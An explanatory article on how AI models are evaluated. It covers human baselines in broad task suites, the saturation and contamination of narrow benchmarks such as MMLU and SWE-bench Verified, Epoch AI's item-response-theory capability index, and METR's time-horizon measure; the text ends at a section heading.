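# Measuring AI on broad sets of real tasks with human comparison, and on narrow benchmarks

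## What a broad, human-compared test suite is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most familiar benchmarks are narrow. Each tests one kind of skill, such as school mathematics or fixing bugs in code, and a program usually marks the answers. A broad suite is a set of realistic tasks from many kinds of work, such as preparing a tax return or writing a lesson plan. It is hard to tell whether 40% is a good score on such a mixture, so the people who build broad suites usually add a human baseline, a measurement of how people perform on the same tasks.

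Narrow benchmarks that were expected to stay hard for years now reach saturation in months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Saturation means that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models. An older reason to want broader tests is that a score is useful only if it is evidence about something beyond the questions themselves. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that users care about whether a model can do mathematics, which determines whether it can file their taxes, rather than how it does on a particular set of problems. Psychologists have the same difficulty with personality traits, which nobody can observe directly. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers claim it measures.

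Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The metric may not reflect the phenomenon. For example, candidates take AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good AIME score therefore does not predict how well a model calculates with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline.

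### How to build one

A broad suite shortens the inference, because its tasks are samples of the work that people want to know about. For that to hold, somebody has to carry out roughly these steps:

1. Define the population of work that the result should describe, for instance the paid tasks of office occupations in one country.
2. Sample tasks from that population by a stated rule.
3. Have qualified people attempt the sampled tasks with the same instructions, files and tools as the AI.
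4. Give all the work to graders who do not know which pieces came from the AI, and have them apply one standard to everything.
5. Report the AI's success rate, the share of its attempts that the graders judge complete, beside the people's success rate.

The tasks in a suite can be drawn from a catalogue of jobs or from records of how people use AI. For *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They took 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, management, and computing and mathematics. For *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) looked at what people already ask AI to do. One of their sources covered more than four million prompts to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and the 100 most frequent tasks, out of some 35,000,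 made up just over half of all use. A suite built from usage data would measure how well AI serves its present users, while one built from O\*NET is better evidence about jobs because it includes tasks that nobody yet gives to a chatbot.

Whatever population of tasks a test suite draws from, it can include only those that fit the test's format. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler wanted exams that a model could take in text alone, without tools, and only 149 of the 2,058 tasks (7%) qualified. Many of the others required images or a virtual lab. Results on the 149 are not direct evidence about the other 93%, and there is no reason to expect the two groups to be equally hard for AI. Bean and colleagues found that sampling is often looser than this. In their review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on whatever data was at hand, another 27.0% did so in part, and only 17.1% used any random sampling.

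Blind grading helps prevent graders from marking work up or down because a machine produced it, though a grader may still recognise a model's style. An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's work, is cheaper than a human expert, but del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler cite evidence that such judges favour text written in their own style.

### A worked example

Suppose ten qualified office workers each attempt five tasks once, and an AI model attempts each task ten times.

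| Task | People who succeed (of 10) | AI attempts that succeed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a meeting time that suits three diaries | 10 | 0 |
| Copy a scanned invoice into a spreadsheet | 10 | 0 |
| Summarise a long contract without error | 6 | 10 |
| Find the mistake in a set of accounts | 3 | 10 |
| Solve a hard delivery-routing problem | 1 | 10 |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |

It would be true to report that the model performs at the human average, even though it always fails two tasks that every person completes. The model could never complete an order for a firm that needs both tasks done for each one.

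The tie also depends on counting the five tasks equally. Weighting each task by its share of the working day, *w*ᵢ, gives an overall success rate of *S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the success rate on task *i*. If the first two tasks take up 40% of the day each and the other three share the remaining 20% equally, the model's rate is 20% and the people's is 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3, or about 87%. With the same success rates on each task, a suite made up of only the last three would put the model ahead, at 100% to the people's 33%.

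Real data show some of this unevenness. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 20 models on 960 questions about images. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, while individual models missed up to 353 that most people got right. But the eleven strongest models rarely all failed on the same easy question. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of these models. The gaps were therefore largely specific to each model, and averaging over models would have hidden them.

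### Three ways to compare AI with people

The simplest comparison is the one in the table, the human success rate on the same tasks. It leaves out effort, so a person who finishes in ten minutes counts the same as one who needs all day, and a cheap run of a model counts the same as an expensive one. In *Gaia2* (2026), a suite of simulated assistant tasks, an average human annotator can solve every task, which puts people ahead of the models on success. But the annotators were slower than all the models, partly because they had to work through the test's own interface instead of an ordinary operating system.

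Much paid work has no single right answer, so some suites score it by head-to-head preference. Graders compare the AI's work with a professional's on the same task, and the suite reports a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work to be as good or better. This rate doesn't show whether either piece was usable, because the better of two bad reports still wins. It also doesn't show how serious a loss was, since losing over a slightly clumsy layout counts the same as losing over an error that would lose the client's case.

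The third comparison uses human working time. Researchers time people on each task, then estimate a model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that they predict the model will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. This puts tasks that take people seconds and tasks that take them days on a single scale. But the estimates depend on who is timed. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, acknowledges as a limitation that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it timed. It also left failed attempts out of its times. Treating each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it would have made the estimated task times longer. Working time also doesn't show why a task takes long, so an hour of tedious copying counts the same as an hour of hard thought.

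### What makes a human baseline weak

The simplest fault in a human baseline is testing too few people. If half of all qualified people can do a task, there is a one-in-eight chance that three testers will all pass it, which would make it look as if everyone can do it. Readers often can't check how many people were tested. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 gave no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it.

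Choosing the wrong people can distort a human comparison more than choosing too few. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) quotes results for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 86.4%, compared with 34.5% for non-specialists and an estimated 89.8% for experts. GPT-4 was therefore either far above "human performance" or slightly below it, depending on which group it was compared with.

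Incentives also affect human scores. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from coloured grids. Its makers reported that a human panel scored 100%, but Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* that this meant at least two people had solved each puzzle. The average person solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted. Participants had a fixed amount of time, a reward for each correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, so they could earn more by skipping puzzles that looked hard. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault infer that a fair average would be lower still. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the reward was $5 per task on top of a show-up fee of $115–150, and on some puzzles only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

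Poorly motivated human testers can badly distort an estimate of a model's current level while changing the forecast of when models will reach human level much less. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with METR's human testers, whose incentives METR concedes were weak, and finds that the model had basically caught up with them. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon on the post's measure falls to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which models reach human level only moves from early to late 2026.

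The human score also depends on the conditions of the test. In *HumanVQA*, 153 people answered the same questions under four arrangements. Those who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time, and only 6 models beat them. Few benchmark-makers would use an 80-millisecond glimpse as a baseline, but even with unlimited viewing time, showing the question before the image added 5.2 points. On V\*, a benchmark of small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while the best arrangement in *HumanVQA* gave 60.6%, perhaps because participants could not zoom in.

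Several groups have tried to write rules to prevent such faults. Wei and colleagues (2025), in a position paper, drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and used it to review 115 baselines from evaluations of AI models. They judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support the frequent claims of "superhuman" performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they had. Reports must also describe any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why there is no human baseline. These rules mostly concern disclosure, so a report could follow them and still rely on a baseline of five volunteers, but readers would be able to see that.

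### GAIA and the human lead of 2023

GAIA is the best-known early example of a benchmark on which people far outscored AI. Mialon and colleagues published it in November 2023, departing from the trend toward ever harder exams. Its 466 questions are conceptually simple and often tedious. For one, the test-taker must find the enrolment figure listed on the US National Institutes of Health website for a particular clinical trial on acne patients. For a harder one, the test-taker must identify the smaller-looking of two astronauts in a NASA photograph, find which astronaut group they belonged to, and work out how many minutes another member of that group spent in space. Every question has one short answer, so a program can mark it.

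People scored 92%, taking from about 6 minutes on the simplest questions to 17 on the most complex. GPT-4 scored 15%, even with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) that the researchers picked by hand for each question. The human score comes from the annotators who checked the questions. Two new people answered each question independently, and the team repaired or dropped questions where answers disagreed. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguity, but it also tends to remove questions that people get wrong, and no similar filter removed questions that the models got wrong. The filtering cannot explain a gap of 77 points, though it could easily matter for a gap of five.

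By 2026 the best systems were within two points of the human figure. *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 91.36% for a Lenovo system as of 6 February. On the official GAIA leaderboard, the top entry on the questions with hidden answers reached 93.36% on 3 June, about four questions in 300 above the human figure. The organisers have closed the board for the public questions because it was no longer informative.

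These entries are elaborate systems, and the June one combines four different models. Scores are lower with general-purpose scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step through a task. The best score on Princeton's independent leaderboard, *GAIA Benchmark*, was 64.85% on the 165 public questions when the newest models listed dated from August 2025. Later, *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reported 74.6% for the strongest generalist agent on that leaderboard, and 76.4% and 72.7% for two agents run for the paper. Humans therefore no longer lead the best systems on GAIA, but these three general-purpose agents were still 16 to 19 points below the human score of 92%.

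### Early calls for harder tasks and better records

While GAIA collected tasks that take a few minutes, METR (formerly ARC Evals) was asking the public for much longer ones. It offered money for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally more than twenty, in a call that it was still updating in early 2024. METR wanted the difficulty to come more from ordinary problems at work, such as messy data or a broken software installation, than from one clever puzzle.

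Across the whole collection, METR wanted difficulty spread fairly evenly, because a set that is half easy and half very hard would show rapid progress, then none, then rapid progress again, regardless of how steadily the models improved. It also wanted agents to get stuck for different reasons on different tasks. If every task depended on web browsing, a small improvement in browsing would look like a large improvement in general ability. METR preferred a robust rubric, a written list of criteria that a human applies, to an automatic score that it could not trust.

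Someone other than the task's author also had to do a trial run of each task and log their progress every half hour. The documentation had to state that person's skill level, background knowledge and tools. METR paid three times the estimated cost of having a human do the task, plus a possible bonus. A task that took ten hours at $100 an hour would earn $3,000 before any bonus. A later version of the programme offered $300 per professional hour, and METR has since paused the programme indefinitely.

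Some forum commentators want that kind of record for every benchmark. A benchmark's makers would report the human testers' skill level, how long they took and the market rate for their time, and anyone who then tests a model would report the money and clock time it used. Researchers could then combine many kinds of benchmarks into one estimate of the time horizon. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault ask for less about cost and more about the spread of human ability. They want results for at least two people or groups at different points in the range, with an honest estimate of where those points lie. Finding these people may be harder than writing the tasks. One contributor of a twenty-hour task to METR recalled that writing it took under twenty hours, and that most of the effort went into the required format and into recruiting and managing the tester.

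## Narrow benchmarks and the index Epoch AI builds from them

MMLU is a narrow benchmark even though it covers 57 subjects, because it tests only one skill, choosing the right answer from four. Wolfe, in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, notes that MMLU's makers deliberately avoided open-ended answers because a program can mark a multiple-choice answer by matching a string of text. Marking therefore costs next to nothing, anyone can repeat the test on next year's models, and anyone can read the questions to see what a score covers. A suite that relies on professional graders is much harder to repeat, because each new model needs another round of paid grading and a new panel may apply a different standard.

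Machine learning owes much of its progress to tests that are easy to run and repeat. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let builders do anything they like with the training set, and have them compete for the best results on the test set. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, thinks critics and defenders of benchmarks talk past each other because they have different uses in mind. A benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a model is ready for a job. To guide researchers, MMLU only had to rank better models above worse ones, and for some years it did.

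### From floor to ceiling

When MMLU appeared in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be noise. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

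The usual response is to write harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025 with questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best model at first scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the record was 44.7%. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from the end of 2023, lasted longer than most. Its makers had experts try one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists. Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he says that models only really saturated GPQA in the winter of 2025.

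In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham thinks that the design of such tests is now obsolete. Their tasks are text-only, easy to grade and doable by human experts within several hours, and he advises test-makers to give up at least one of these features. His colleagues ran a small experiment that needed pictures but was still easy to grade. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked at which step each part was first used. Top models scored around 40%.

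### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

MMLU scores rose so close to the maximum that the benchmark could no longer measure improvement. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, had a similar ceiling, and models had also seen the answers.

Each problem in the original SWE-bench (2023) comes from a bug report or request that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes every test in two sets it never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the change works, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. Some of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

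OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests imported a function named *get_annotation*, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. For example, one original fix had dealt with three bugs, but the description given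 to the model covered only one.

The 138 problems were the ones on which o3 did worst, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass any of those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the record score was already within a few points of that.

The second problem is contamination, meaning that a model saw test material during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that was not specified in the description, and the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact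 details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination using the same procedure.

### Burnham's case for keeping exams narrow

Even when an exam has no errors or leaks, a good mark may not predict performance on anything else. A high mark in the bar exam is reasonable evidence that a person will make a competent lawyer. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) attributes this to the exam's purpose, which is to test whether humans have the knowledge and reasoning that legal practice needs. But the exam covers only part of the job, and it works partly because people who can apply the law to an invented case can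 usually also read a client's file and notice that a page is missing.

Burnham argues in *Contra Benchmark Heterogeneity* that exam-style tests of AI should stay narrow, because the correlations that let exam scores predict practical skill in people may not hold in AI. A score on graduate science questions can then simply mean that a model answers those questions well, whereas a total over science, law and history questions has no such simple meaning. The main reason to add up those scores is a belief that the total reflects some general ability, which is doubtful without those correlations.

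*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) made a related objection to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. Researchers treated both as measures of general progress, although any such collection is finite and specific to its context. GPQA is a more recent case. Tom Adamczewski, Burnham's colleague, said in the podcast that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than such models did. Burnham answered that the scores had always been good evidence of how well models solve self-contained science problems, and that people had expected too much from benchmarks.

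Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* provides some evidence against Burnham's premise, finding that models' rankings agree closely across different benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so the rankings would agree even if models of the same generation had quite different strengths. The agreement is also only among benchmarks, while the doubt is about whether performance on an exam carries over to a job. The tests also overlap, and Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth three independent data points.

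A better argument for breadth is that a narrow test doesn't measure anything outside its subject. A firm that wants an assistant for its accounts and correspondence learns little from a chemistry score. But it could get that breadth from several narrow tests reported separately, without a combined score, and Lizka is more hopeful about such sets than about aggregates. Burnham's objection also applies less to a broad suite of real tasks than to a broad exam. He said in the podcast that if a benchmark's tasks come from work people care about, nobody should need to generalise far beyond them.

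### Item response theory

Epoch AI nevertheless combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. The method comes from educational testing, where students often sit different papers. If one student gets half marks on an easy paper and another gets half marks on a hard one, the marks alone don't show who is better. Nobody can tell how hard a paper is, either, without knowing something about the people who sat it. Item response theory estimates both at once. In a common version each student has an ability *θ*, each question has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, and the probability of a right answer is

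*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% for more able students and falls towards 0% for weaker ones, and the slope sets how fast. Written as odds, the formula is *P*/(1 − *P*) = e^(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), so with a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the table of who answered what correctly. A question is rated hard if students who do well on other questions get it wrong, so nobody has to judge its difficulty in advance.

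### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put AI models in the place of students and whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

*C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its slope. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but the index is Epoch AI's product.

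The formula allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model takes both, scoring 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the third model is 1.39/0.1 = 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty. The same calculation puts it 13.9 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty. A score of 50% places a model exactly at its benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is almost 28 points ahead of the old one.

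If a comparison relied on a single linking model, one odd result would spoil it. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores together, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses 41 benchmarks. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling are of little use for comparing it with other models.

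Benchmarks have different slopes, meaning that scores rise faster with capability on some than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off in test design. Questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply over a narrow range of capability. Varying the difficulty widens that range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

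Epoch AI sets the index's scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. It has to choose two values because benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Predictions stay the same if 100 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. The two chosen values have no margin of error by definition, and every other model's margin of error applies to its position relative to them.

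A single number per model fits benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions account for about 81% of the variation, on average. The errors follow a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found two components, general capability and one he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Claude's lead in software engineering persists in recent models, while the gap in mathematics may be closing.

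The index also has the flaws of the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They used each benchmark's average score because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Epoch AI adds that developers can train for particular benchmarks, so the index overrates some models. Makers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) seem to do this more, it says. A highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very good in its field.

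### Human experts on the same scale

Most readers would understand a capability of 150 better if they knew where people fall on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on it by adding groups of them to the data as if they were models, using human scores from the benchmarks' own papers. On GPQA's hardest subset, for instance, specialists score 70% or 81%, depending on the source, while PhD-level people from other fields score 22%, slightly below chance.

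In the lab's fit, GPT-5 scored 2.81 on Ho and colleagues' original scale, which has smaller numbers. Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, specialists 2.54 and committees of specialists 2.97. "Top performers", such as a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 4.53. By this measure, the best models overtook individual specialists in 2025.

That order depends on the lab's decision to first remove eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and abstract puzzles that people find easy. With all 38 included, average people ranked above specialists. The index's difficulty estimates come largely from AI results, so average people got a lot of credit because they had mostly taken tests on which AI did poorly, while the specialists had mostly taken hard science exams. The anchors therefore apply to technical exam questions and little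 else. They also rest on little data, since most groups had only two to four scores, and one of the skilled generalists' scores came from a single computer science student. When a reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, the lab replied that it was claiming only that models match experts' accuracy on closed-ended questions.

Its follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one. The lab named them after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps) and "legacy QA" (old question-answering tests). Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs at first gave different sets of abilities. The lab had to assume that specialists are at least as good as generalists on every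 ability, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last.

In six of the ten runs, models at the end of August 2026 were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, which the post attributes more to breadth of recall than to research skill. They were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic capabilities. On fluid intelligence they had probably passed average people, and the trend pointed to them reaching the level of specialists by spring 2027. The other four runs fit the scores equally well but place the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities, so that models would soon be ahead of all of them. It is hard to choose between the two results because the human positions on agentic capabilities are based on only a handful of measurements. The forecast for fluid intelligence may already be too slow. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which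 runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks that define fluid intelligence.

### The records of November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. In September, it had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's score of 150 at its release in August 2025, the best score would have reached about 167 or 168 by November 2026, about six points below the actual record.

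A gain of a given size on the index raises a model's expected score on a particular benchmark by an amount that depends on that benchmark's slope. A year's progress of 14 points would take a model from 50% to 75% on WeirdML and from 50% to 95% on ARC-AGI. These percentages don't measure hours saved or jobs completed, so the index can't show how much more work a model at 174 can do than one at 169. Its zero is also arbitrary, so 174 is not 3% more of anything. Lizka complains more broadly that people do arithmetic on benchmark scores that have no natural unit, looking for accelerations and extending trends. Epoch AI responds that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That makes it reasonable to compare rates of progress on the index, but other things people care about need not grow in proportion to it. When the index launched,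 a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so adding points to the index corresponded to multiplying the time horizon.

### General Scales, a rival approach

Epoch AI's method treats a benchmark as hard if AI models do badly on it, and the estimates can shift whenever new results arrive. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) bases difficulty on the content of the questions. A language model rates each question on written scales for how much it demands of various abilities. Researchers then measure how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives a profile of its abilities, and they use the profile to predict whether it will succeed on a new question. According to the paper, average scores can't do this. A score of 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark is little help in predicting whether the model will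 solve a particular question, even a very easy or a very hard one, or how well it will do on other mathematics benchmarks.

The *ADELE technical blog* for the General Scales approach also questions whether anyone can recover the structure of AI abilities from scores alone. Ilic (2023) found one general factor, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, and Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI found two. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover enough of the relevant abilities, a problem psychologists spent decades working on in human testing. General Scales avoids this problem by choosing the abilities in advance, but the quality of its profiles then depends on that choice and on the language model's ratings. It also needs results for individual questions, which Ho and colleagues could not get for many benchmarks.

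## METR's software tasks, measured in human working time

METR's test suite measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index and General Scales. It falls between a narrow benchmark and a broad suite. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the longer tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and many of the tasks resemble parts of a real job. But nearly all the tasks involve software, and programs score the results.

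### Three sources of tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the suite, which has 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems that should each take an expert about eight hours. The other 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds.

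In a three-second task, the test-taker picks out the shell script from four files, one of which is called "run.sh". A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, the test-taker gets example files in two data formats and must infer the rules for converting one into the other, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a stock-trade simulator run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

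Kwa and colleagues needed the 66 very short tasks to measure the oldest models. GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so it would have scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, and without the short tasks the record of progress could not have started before 2023. They wrote all 66 before seeing any AI attempt them, so they could not choose tasks that would produce a neat trend.

### How METR timed people

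For HCAST, METR timed outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Across HCAST and RE-Bench, people made 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded.

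A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% longer. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no successful timed attempt, so its researchers estimated the length.

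METR uses a different rule for RE-Bench, whose tasks have no natural stopping point because people are told to get the best result they can. It counts each of these tasks as eight hours long, and an AI passes if it at least matches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours. METR's own staff did the one-to-30-second items, using a web page that stopped the clock when they chose an answer.

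### The formula

METR runs each model several times on every task, about eight times in the original study, inside a scaffold that lets it write files and run commands. Every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits the same kind of curve as in item response theory, but it uses the logarithm of the human time where an exam-setter would have to estimate a question's difficulty:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

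*P* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. *β* is the success–duration slope, which sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the *h* and *β* that best fit the model's passes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks that are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that a family of 16 variants counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

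The formula is easier to use when written as odds:

*P* / (1 − *P*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

A task as long as the horizon has 1-to-1 odds of success, or a 50% chance. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A slope close to 1 fits both figures. With a slope of 1, the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task, so an 80% success rate (odds of 4 to 1) falls at a quarter of 59 minutes, or just under 15. The model should then succeed about 92% of the time on a five-minute task, 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

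These are averages over all tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks vary a great deal. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A user who knew which kind of task they had could predict the result much better than they could from the horizon alone.

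According to the same page, a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does the horizon mean that people can safely hand over every task shorter than two hours, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of under 40 seconds, but Kwa's note for METR rejects such figures because measuring them would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

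### From a seven-month doubling to a faster one

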